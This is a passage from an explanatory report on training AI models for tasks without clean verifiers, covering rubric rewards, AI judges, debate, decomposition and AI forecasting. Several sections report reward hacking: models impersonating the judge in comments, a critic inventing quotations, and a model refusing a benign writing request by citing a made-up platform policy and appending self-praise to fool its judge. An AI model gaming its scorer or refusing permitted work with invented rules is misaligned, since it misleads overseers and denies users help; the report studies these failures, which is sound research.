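This looks more like a limit on transfer than a shortfall that more practice could fix. The other team's different training procedure may have lowered the score, and a single chat benchmark can't establish a general rule. But the result is consistent with the math-trained model's score leveling off after five passes. Extra practice may make up for the differences between closely related tasks, such as solving proofs and judging them, but help much less in carrying skill from competition mathematics to open-ended advice.

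### When nobody can score the target task

When a task is hard to supervise, developers might train a model on an easier task that resembles it, which researchers call a training proxy. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from alignment research, where the target task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. A possible proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those results are known and a program can score the predictions.

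The two tasks look similar, and a model that predicts test results well may have learned a lot about what drives other models' behavior. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the model has learned to predict something else, and its score on the proxy task would be just as high. The measure of transfer can't detect this either, because it requires scores on the true task, which no one can supply.

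Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying the problem on substitute tasks whose answers somebody knows. One is a task that only specialists can judge, so that their verdict shows whether the training carried over. Another is a research problem that people solved after the model's training cutoff. A researcher could give the model the notes from the middle of such a project, ask it to continue, and compare its choices with the project's eventual findings.

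## Rubrics, AI judges and debate in place of a verifier

Developers don't have to rely on transfer from mathematics if they can score open-ended work directly. They can already do this with reward models, and in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training with a reward model improved conversation far more than training on math did. But models in training learn to exploit reward models, so researchers have been looking for better scorers. The fourth premise of the forecast is that none of these substitutes matches a verifier.

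### Rubrics written for each question

A rubric replaces one vague judgment with a list of narrower ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, working from reference answers. The model labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Another model, the judge, then decided which criteria an answer met:

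reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind. An answer tells the patient to call an ambulance (essential), uses plain language (optional) and avoids recommending a dangerous drug (pitfall), but doesn't ask about other medicines (important). The criteria it meets have a total weight of 2.2 out of 2.9, so its reward is 0.76. An ordinary verifier is equivalent to a rubric with a single criterion. In another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall.

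Gunjal and colleagues compared this with training on a judge's rating without any rubric. The best rubric method raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would turn a score of 20 into about 26. A smaller experiment on HealthBench questions helps to explain where the improvement came from:

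| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric added about eight points even without a reference answer, which is encouraging for fields that have none. Including a reference answer added another four. But the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged answers both in training and in the final HealthBench evaluation, so some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy that judge. The multiple-choice result is less open to this objection, but the gain there was much smaller.

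Developers can also combine rubrics with verifiers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which combining verifier rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

A program that matches text can't grade most exam answers in law or economics, because the same answer can have many wordings. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used a generative verifier instead. This is a language model that reads the question, an expert's reference answer and the last line of the response, and then outputs 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The reward comes from the probabilities the verifier assigns to these two outputs:

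reward = P(1) ÷ (P(0) + P(1))

If the verifier assigns a probability of 0.6 to 1 and 0.2 to 0, the reward is 0.75. Answers the verifier is unsure about therefore get partial credit, which makes the reward continuous, one of the useful properties on Wei's list.

Su and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 6,000 college exam questions from 48 subjects. It scored 15.0% before training, 24.2% when trained with exact text matching, 27.3% when trained on the generative verifier's scores of 1 or 0, and 31.2% when trained on the verifier's probabilities.

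This makes verifier-based training possible in much of medicine, law and economics, as long as someone has already written down the right answer. It can't help when experts don't know the answer or disagree about it.

### Judges that reason before scoring

When there is no reference answer, a judge that reasons at length before scoring a response ought to be harder to fool than one that scores it immediately. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard for quality. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, some by answering immediately and others by reasoning first. They then trained three other models to earn high scores from the smaller judges, and used gpt-oss-120b to grade their responses.

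Most models trained with judges that answered immediately eventually got the highest possible score from their own judge. The authority's scores for the same models rose at first and then fell, and using a larger judge only delayed the fall. Giving the judge a rubric raised its agreement with the authority from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect, but the model still learned to exploit the judge. Rubrics may therefore be less robust than the results from Gunjal and colleagues suggest.

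The authority's scores for models trained with reasoning judges kept improving, and rose steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues then read responses from one of these models, based on Llama 3.1. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed, the model refused and cited a platform policy it had made up. It then added a line that appeared to end the response, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct. The model did this consistently in the 100 examples they inspected.

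The judge gave such answers high marks even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. The model won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark.

These judges are old, and current models may detect such a crude trick. But the experiment also shows that a judge's agreement with an authority on a fixed test poorly predicts what happens in training. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the authority slightly less (85.9) than a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion (87.8), yet the authority's ratings fell only for models trained with the non-reasoning judge.

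### Random and systematic error

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect scorers and concluded that the structure of the scorers' errors matters more than how many there are. Errors are random if their likelihood depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word.

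Random errors weaken the training signal but usually leave its direction unchanged. Suppose a judge accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b. Correct answers then get an average reward of 1 − b and wrong answers get a, so

average benefit of being correct = 1 − a − b

If a judge rejects 15% of correct answers and accepts 15% of incorrect ones, correct answers earn 0.70 more reward on average than incorrect ones, compared with 1 under a perfect judge. More training can often make up for this weaker signal.

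An experiment from April 2026 supports this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems and deliberately reversed some of the test results to add noise. Gupta and Joshi report the main finding as a loss of less than 2 points with up to 15% noise. A later version of the work, with more training runs, reports an average loss of less than 1 point with up to 20% noise and about 2 points with 30%. The estimates are rough, and the true loss at 20% could be almost 3 points.

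Plesner and colleagues usually reversed the results of all the model's answers to a problem together. In the earlier GRPO example, where two of eight answers passed, this would change a passing answer's advantage from +1.73 to −1.73. If results are reversed 15% of the time, the average advantage is 0.85 × 1.73 − 0.15 × 1.73, or +1.21, so training still favors the right answers. Reversing each answer's result separately did more damage, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864 at a rate of 10%.

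*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes even this much tolerance. It argues that noise does real harm and points out that the noise in real data is often not purely random.

The Python experiment is a poor guide to a judge that makes the same mistake every time, because Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise whenever the model returned to a problem. The model therefore had no way to write answers that would attract favorable errors. They note that their experiments do not cover "persistent verifier blind spots." When they replaced the unit tests with an AI judge, the result depended heavily on the judge. The model trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached only 0.704 and then got worse, while the scores the judge gave kept rising.

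Verifiers make systematic errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of tasks sampled from a well-known coding benchmark. For 28.5% of those tasks, an automated attacker found a program change that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests. AI judges can be much easier to exploit, and some have approved a response that contained only a colon.

### How a model learns what its judge overrates

Suppose a developer trains a model to write policy memos, and an AI judge approves or rejects each one. Half of the memos are sound. The judge judges 90% of ordinary memos correctly, but it approves 95% of memos that contain a table of precise cost estimates, whether or not they are sound. At first, only 5% of the memos have such a table.

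The judge is wrong about 10% of the memos without a table and 50% of those with one. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 50%, or 12%, which is lower than the 15% noise in the Python experiment. But adding a table to an unsound memo raises its chance of approval from 10% to 95%, while correcting the analysis without adding a table raises it only to 90%, so the model gains more from including a table than from getting the analysis right.

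Training therefore makes tables more common. If each round multiplied the odds of a table by 1.5, the share of memos with one would rise from 5% to 75% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty. Once every memo has a table, sound and unsound memos have the same chance of approval, and training no longer rewards sound analysis. If half of the memos are still sound, the judge is now wrong about half of them, although the judge itself hasn't changed. A judge with 12% random errors would have remained useful throughout:

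| | Random errors | Weakness for tables |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate at the start | 12% | 12% |
| Benefit of adding a table at the start | 0 | 0.45 |
| Error rate once every memo has a table | 12% | 50% |
| Benefit of sound analysis at that point | 0.76 | 0 |

More votes from the same judge would not remove its bias toward tables. Adding other judges would help only if they had different biases, and Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading AI judges together were worth only about two independent votes.

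In Hogarth's terms, the model's practice has turned a fairly kind learning environment into a wicked one. The model produces the evidence of its own success, like the doctor who infected his patients and so confirmed his diagnoses, and a developer who watches only the rewards will see what looks like steady improvement.

Similar things happen in real training runs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model's success rate on arithmetic problems ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. In another case, an AI judge could be fooled by phrases that introduce a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

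A model can learn to exploit a judge's weakness only if it sometimes produces the triggering feature by chance and is rewarded often enough when it does. When a trigger like "python" worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. But a low initial error rate doesn't rule out an exploitable weakness in a judge, because the model's initial answers may rarely contain the feature that triggers it.

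### Training with a critic

Debate is meant to correct a judge's mistakes by showing the judge an opponent's criticism of each answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than true ones against an equally capable opponent.

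In the Google DeepMind paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play two roles on competition math problems. As the solver, it wrote a solution, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker Gemini model then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes favored the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. In the debate runs, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

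The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with a critic, and 77.3% with a verifier. The critic therefore closed 45% of the gap between the unaided judge and the verifier.

The results after the peak are more important, because developers who have no correct answers to measure against can't tell when to stop training. They need a method that doesn't get worse if they continue for too long. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did so in almost every solution, and its accuracy declined. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

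The critic exploited the judge as well. In early runs with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing a great deal. Kenton and colleagues found that limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they think debate training without such restrictions probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply compensated for much of the judge's weakness.

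Debate may also work best in mathematics, where a judge can check the algebra in the particular line a critic points to. In a dispute about housing policy, the objection may concern how landlords will behave, which the judge can't check by reading more carefully.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, identified when a critic is useful. On programming and logic tasks, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models. In these three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Neither was true of the other two pairs, where the critic made no difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and such a rule would be hard to apply in policy or ethics, because testing whether the critic is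 better than the judge requires questions with known answers.

### Debate in front of people

People may benefit from debate more consistently than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for a series of experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. In the main experiment, a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not help. Even after a debate, people did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due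 to chance.

Human judges make systematic errors too, and debate does not remove them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a persuasive device such as professional jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, these devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

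The researchers kept only debates in which the device swayed at least one AI judge. This makes the effect larger than a random choice of devices would, but training similarly selects for whatever persuades the judge. If both debaters learned the same devices, the effects might partly cancel out. The researchers gave the devices to only one side at a time, so they didn't test this.

### Splitting a judgment into parts

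Some questions are too large to judge even with a critic's help. Decomposition repeatedly splits a claim into smaller pieces until a judge can check each one, but checking all of them soon becomes impractical. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the number of pieces as qᵈ, where q is the number of parts at each split and d is the number of levels. Five parts at each of six levels make 15,625 pieces. In a debate, the opponent can pick the part it considers weakest at each level, so the judge checks only one final piece.

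A dishonest debater can win a debate by hiding the flaw in a part of the argument that is harder to settle than the original question. One proposed remedy is prover–estimator debate, in which one system, the prover, splits a claim into parts and another, the estimator, estimates each part's probability. The prover then chooses which part to examine further, and gets a higher reward for finding one where the estimator's probability is badly wrong. In theory, this removes the benefit of hiding a flaw.

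Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two 1-billion-parameter models to play this game on reading-comprehension questions. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, rather than learning to argue honestly. Models this small may be too weak to play the game, so the failure is limited evidence about larger ones. Guan and Hou believe size is not the whole explanation, because training may not find an honest strategy even when the rewards favor one in theory.

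A more basic difficulty is that the parts may be as hard to judge as the whole. In the scheming example from Bowkis and colleagues, one part is judging whether a single experiment is relevant. Experts may disagree even about that, and a mistake could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Decomposition is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the original question, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

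*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) deals with a similar problem in agents that invent their own subtasks, which have no answer key. It trains the agent to judge its subtasks with a rubric, and trains the rubric on an external verifier's or judge's verdicts about which attempts succeeded. This method needs a reliable external check, which it can then extend to many more tasks.

### Whether "uncheckable" describes the task or the model

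Rubrics, AI judges and debate all work better when somebody can recognize a good answer. An objection to the fourth premise is that whether somebody can do this isn't a fixed property of a task, because a task can look uncheckable when current models are too bad at it for a checker to be useful.

In 2026, a researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from the original debate paper. The judge in that experiment is a small image classifier that must identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two debaters take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many each attempt met.

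The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, which could already define the classifier. A pass-or-fail measure made the ability seem to appear suddenly with GPT-5, because almost every earlier attempt failed. o1 was the first model to build a genuine debate game, in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the debaters cooperate instead of compete. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

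In 2023, developers could hardly have trained a model on this task. GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group gets the same score, and early attempts were so far from correct that even scoring them against the list of 14 requirements would have shown little difference between them. Once models could write partly correct programs, the list separated better attempts from worse ones and could have served as a rubric.

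This is a single task with three attempts per model. The debate paper had been public since 2018, so later models may have seen other people's versions of the experiment in training. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that models are making no progress when their output is unusable, or that a task nobody can check today will remain uncheckable.

The case for extending this to policy is weaker. The researcher could list the requirements because a published paper described the finished experiment, and anyone could run the code. An expert could also list many requirements for a housing analysis, such as correct sums, an accurate account of the law and attention to both tenants and owners. Developers could train models on such a list, and models may be getting steadily better at meeting these requirements even while their analyses as a whole remain unusable.

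But the list might leave out the consideration that determines whether the policy works, such as how builders will respond to it. Training on the list would not reward the model for including it, and the omission would do the same kind of damage as the judge's bias toward tables. Experts might notice the omission when they read better drafts, or when a similar policy fails elsewhere. They could then correct the list, though perhaps only after years.

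In ethics, people can agree on some requirements for an essay, such as consistency and a fair answer to the main objections. Two essays on what people owe to future generations could meet all of these requirements and reach opposite conclusions. A longer list of requirements could favor one essay only if the people who wrote the list had already taken a side.

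## Policy judgment and forecasting: outcomes that come late or never

Policy is easier to test than ethics because almost every policy question is partly about outcomes that people can eventually observe. A government that raises its minimum wage will find out what happened to employment, but not what would have happened without the increase. It also can't determine from statistics whether the increase was worth making.

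### Three judgments in one policy choice

Suppose a state is considering raising its minimum wage from $10 to $12. An adviser who recommends this makes three different judgments:

- A forecast, for example that the state's unemployment rate will be below 5% in December of next year. An official statistic will settle this on a known date.
- A causal claim, for example that the rise will cost fewer than 2,000 jobs. This compares the state with a version of itself that kept the old wage, which nobody can observe.
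- A weighing of values, for example that higher pay for many workers justifies the loss of some jobs. People can agree on every figure and still disagree about this.

Only the forecast can be scored cleanly, because economists can estimate the answer to the causal question but have nothing to check the estimate against. *DiffLTM* (2026), a paper on a statistical model for tables of data, gives a real example. In January 2017, Arizona raised its minimum wage from $8.05 to $10.00. The tenth-percentile wage (a tenth of workers earn less) followed the legal minimum almost exactly. To measure the law's effect, *DiffLTM* estimates what wages would have been without it. Synthetic control, a common alternative, estimates this by combining data from other states. The two methods roughly agreed, which is reassuring, but they could still share a mistake.

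### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed about how it was going and what would happen next. He collected checkable political and economic predictions from a growing range of experts and waited to see which came true. He published the results in 2005. The experts had done barely better than random guessing, as the economist Tim Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026).

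Kahneman and Klein blame the environment for this failure. They think large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast, so the task is "simply impossible." They argue that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, his Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a leader losing office by a certain date, and most outcomes were known within a year. Some volunteers got brief training in probability, and some worked in teams, which did better than individuals in randomized trials. The most accurate volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, generally stayed ahead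 of their peers in later years, which luck alone would not explain.

These results show that political events a few months away have patterns that people can learn if someone regularly scores their forecasts. This fits Kahneman and Klein's theory that skill needs a regular environment and clean feedback, but it shows that their verdict on political forecasting was too broad. The tournament didn't test forecasts of events decades away.

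A later tournament did include questions about the distant future. In 2022, 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists, forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, only 38 of the near-term questions had resolved and could be used to judge accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on these questions.

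### How a model practices on past events

Language models can practice forecasting too. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date before betting was due to close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability and received the negative Brier score as its reward, −(probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 50% always earns −0.25.

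Verifier-based training typically reuses problems, and in mathematics a model can be trained on the same one hundreds of times. A forecasting model that is given a question again may reproduce the memorized outcome instead of predicting it, so Turtel and colleagues used each question once, in date order.

The other problem was that GRPO, the widely used training recipe, divides rewards by their standard deviation. Imagine an event with a true probability of 95%, for which the model writes two forecasts, 95% and 100%. If the event happens, the forecast of 100% earns 0.0025 more. If it doesn't, that forecast earns 0.0975 less. The more modest forecast therefore does better on average:

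0.95 × 0.0025 − 0.05 × 0.0975 = −0.0025

But after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, both gaps are the same size. The forecast of 100% now wins 95% of the time and loses by the same margin as it wins, so training pushes the model towards certainty. In the experiment, a model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%.

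The best version of the model, which combined seven forecasts per question, had a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions (lower is better). The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's older o1 model 0.202 and the market's prices 0.151. Training on late and noisy outcomes closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market. Verifier-based training can therefore work for some tasks that a program can't check at once.

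Newer methods also train the model to do its own research. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search the web and read pages before forecasting events 7 to 90 days away. After training on 2,113 questions, its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.254, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, but always answering 50% would have scored 0.250. These were hard questions on which the market was still undecided, and the models couldn't see its prices. The market scored 0.189.

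An outcome can reward poor reasoning. In one sample run, a model was asked whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. It found an article from August 2024, reasoned as if that year's election had not happened yet, and gave a probability of 20%. The question resolved as "no", so the forecast scored well. Such luck should average out, but only over many questions.

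### Keeping the answers out

Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by using past events, but the model may already know the answers. It may have read them in pre-training, or it may find them in a search result with the wrong date. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* describes a set of past questions that couldn't be used to test Claude Opus 4.7, because the model's training data ran to January 2026 and its answers showed signs of leakage.

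Even the choice of questions can reveal answers. If a question asks whether something will happen by December and resolves in March, the answer is almost certainly yes. A test made up of resolved questions would contain too many of these early yeses. Turtel and colleagues therefore kept only questions whose original closing date had passed when they built the test. They also had another model look for news that revealed the outcome. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed results dated after the forecast, and had a model check the rest.

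*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids most of these problems by having models forecast events that haven't happened yet and training them as the outcomes arrive. Three open models improved over successive days of training. *AlphaBet* (2026) scores forecasts made at several dates before each past event, which gives the model more practice per event, although the scores all depend on the same outcome.

Neither approach provides much practice at long-range forecasting. In December 2026, a model whose training data ended that January can practice only on the outcomes of the past 11 months. To practice ten-year forecasts on past events, it would have to know nothing about the last ten years, which would leave it badly out of date as an adviser. Practicing on future events would mean waiting ten years for the outcomes.

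### Where AI forecasters stand in 2026

AI forecasters have improved very quickly on short-range questions. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasts, and found that leading models did about as well as the median forecast of people with little or no experience, and significantly worse than superforecasters. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on this test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

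In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). People had taken the top two places in the spring. But the contest has only about fifty questions, and the blogger Scott Alexander warns in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that luck plays a large part.

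Metaculus also runs a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' average lead:

| Period | Professionals' lead, points per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
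| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The points measure the ratio between the probabilities the two sides gave to what happened. A lead of 20 points means the professionals' probability was typically about 22% higher than the bots', and a lead of 0.26 means it was about 0.3% higher. The summer result, for questions from May to August, is a statistical tie. The tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

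The Metaculus comparison is stronger evidence of parity than ForecastBench, where the superforecasters' predictions date from 2024 and the researchers have to adjust for differences between the questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls these predictions a frozen human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Some of the AI systems' apparent skill may also come from copying market prices. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis, finds that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market prices they were shown.

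How quickly models closed the gap with the best human forecasters matters more for the argument about AI judgment than who is slightly ahead. Models reached roughly the level of the best people within about two years, even though short-range political forecasting gives noisy feedback and no program can check a forecast when the model makes it. It is unclear how much of this came from training on resolved questions, because the leading systems also use better general models, search tools and combinations of several forecasts.

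### Why distant outcomes teach so little

The number of resolved questions limits how much anyone can learn from forecasting. When two forecasters answer the same questions, the difference between their Brier scores varies from one question to the next. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 and one forecaster is truly better by 0.02 on average. After n questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2 ÷ √n. For the true difference to equal two standard errors,

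n = (2 × 0.2 ÷ 0.02)² = 400

Training faces a similar problem, because it depends on measuring which of two ways of reasoning scores better. Collecting 400 short-range questions is manageable. The spring 2026 Metaculus tournament had 297 scored questions, all resolved by May. But for questions about the world in ten years, even the first set of answers takes a decade.

Asking all 400 long-range questions at once helps less than it seems to, because a single war or recession can affect many of the answers. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of just 0.05, the 400 questions provide only as much information as

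400 ÷ (1 + 399 × 0.05) = 19

independent ones. A true difference would then have to be about 0.09 to stand out. Adding more questions would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 20 independent ones. The true difference between forecasters probably also shrinks as events get further away and good forecasters rely more on historical averages. If it falls to 0.01, even independent questions would have to number 1,600.

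This arithmetic also affects how much weight to give published comparisons. Assuming the same standard deviation, the 38 resolved questions in the tournament on long-term risks could reveal only differences of about 0.065 or more, so superforecasters might still be noticeably better or worse than specialists. The 265 test questions that Afifi and colleagues used could reveal only differences of about 0.025 or more, which is over ten times their model's lead over Opus 4.5.

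One partial remedy is to find early events that help predict distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional trees* used interviews with experts to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and bear on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters' estimates implied that these questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. But this measure of informativeness depends on the forecasters' beliefs about how events by 2030 relate to extinction by 2100, and those beliefs can't be tested against outcomes for decades.

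### Predicting what a policy causes

A policymaker usually wants a conditional forecast, which estimates what will happen if the government takes a particular action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers he spoke to in November expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters.

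Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what causes what. In Alexander's example, a bad economy can help the opposition win an election and then continue afterward. "If the opposition wins, the economy will be bad" would be a good forecast, but it would not mean that voting for the opposition harms the economy.

Researchers can test causal judgment by asking models to predict the results of published studies. For *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) collected 10,490 findings from 2,595 economics and finance papers. They gave models a policy or other change and its setting, such as a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 during a regional recession, and asked whether the study had found a positive, negative, mixed or statistically insignificant effect. The best models were right about 84% of the time.

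The models did much worse when a study had found no significant effect, answering correctly only 19% of the time on average. This is a serious weakness for advice on minimum wages, because some of the best-known studies found no loss of jobs. Models also tended to carry a result from one setting over to another. When shown a related study whose result differed from the right answer, they averaged 44% accuracy, although the best model reached 81%. In a small comparison on these cases, three economists got 47% right, while commercial models averaged 36% on the same questions.

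*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 well-known policy findings. GPT-5.2 was right 96.3% of the time and the older GPT-4.1 67.6%. The models' training data probably covered many of these studies. The paper argues that the models weren't simply recalling the findings, because their accuracy was unrelated to how often a study had been cited. But all the studies were prominent, so citation counts may be a poor guide to which ones the models remembered.

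More worryingly, the models' accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt. On questions with three answers, they were right 72% of the time when asked directly. When the prompt mentioned a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, accuracy fell to 34%, about what guessing would achieve. Policymakers often have a favored conclusion, so an adviser who gives way this easily would be of little use to them. Asking each question ten times and taking the most common answer raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, which suggests most errors were systematic.

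Tests based on published studies can't show how well a model judges a policy that nobody has studied. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) describes a way to score new predictions, using policy changes that affected crowdsourced fact-checking on the Chinese social network Weibo. A statistical model uses data from before each policy change to estimate what activity would have been without it. If actual activity is more than 20% higher or lower than this estimate, the policy change counts as having raised or lowered activity. Language models and people can then try to predict the result.

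Developers could use such estimates as rewards, which would give causal claims something like a verifier. But the model would learn to predict the estimate, including its errors. Suppose the estimated number of posts without the policy change is 1,000 and the actual number is 1,300. The 30% difference counts as an increase, but if the correct estimate is 1,100, the difference is only 18% and the right answer is "stable". As with an AI judge, a consistent bias in the statistical method would do more harm than random errors. Real cases are also scarce. The 40 questions in the Weibo test came from only five policy changes.

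### From forecasts to advice

Policy advice depends partly on forecasts, so better forecasting should improve it. A model that has learned to look up historical averages and admit uncertainty when forecasting can do the same in a policy memo. Scoring forecasts also exposes reasoning that only sounds good. Harford observes that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, and a wrong prediction can discredit those justifications.

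A model can make accurate forecasts and still be wrong about what a policy does. Suppose states tend to raise their minimum wages during booms. Employment grows by 3% in states that raise the wage and by 2% in the others. The boom adds 1.5 percentage points in the first group, and the higher wage takes away 0.5. A model that associates wage rises with extra job growth will forecast accurately and receive high rewards. If a governor then asks about raising the wage during a recession, the model may predict that this will add jobs when it would reduce them. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about loans: the model that best predicts which ones perform well may not be the best at estimating how a different interest rate would have changed the outcome.

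Forecasting tournaments also leave out much of an adviser's job. Someone else writes each question, decides which outcome matters and sets the resolution date. Someone advising a government on low pay has to decide whether to consider a tax credit instead of a higher minimum wage, and whether to look at jobs, prices or child poverty. A model could be perfectly calibrated on the questions it gets and still never mention the best option. Even with accurate forecasts of every outcome, the government would have to decide how to weigh a lost job against higher pay for other workers.

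The Forecasting Research Institute is developing a way to test part of this gap. According to Alexander, it is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can observe the decision's effect, which a real government can only estimate. They can then compare a model's causal judgment with its ordinary forecasting in the same game world. A large gap between the two would be a clear reason not to assume that a model that forecasts well also gives good advice. A small gap would be more encouraging, but researchers would still have to judge how far a result from a game with fixed rules applies to a real economy.

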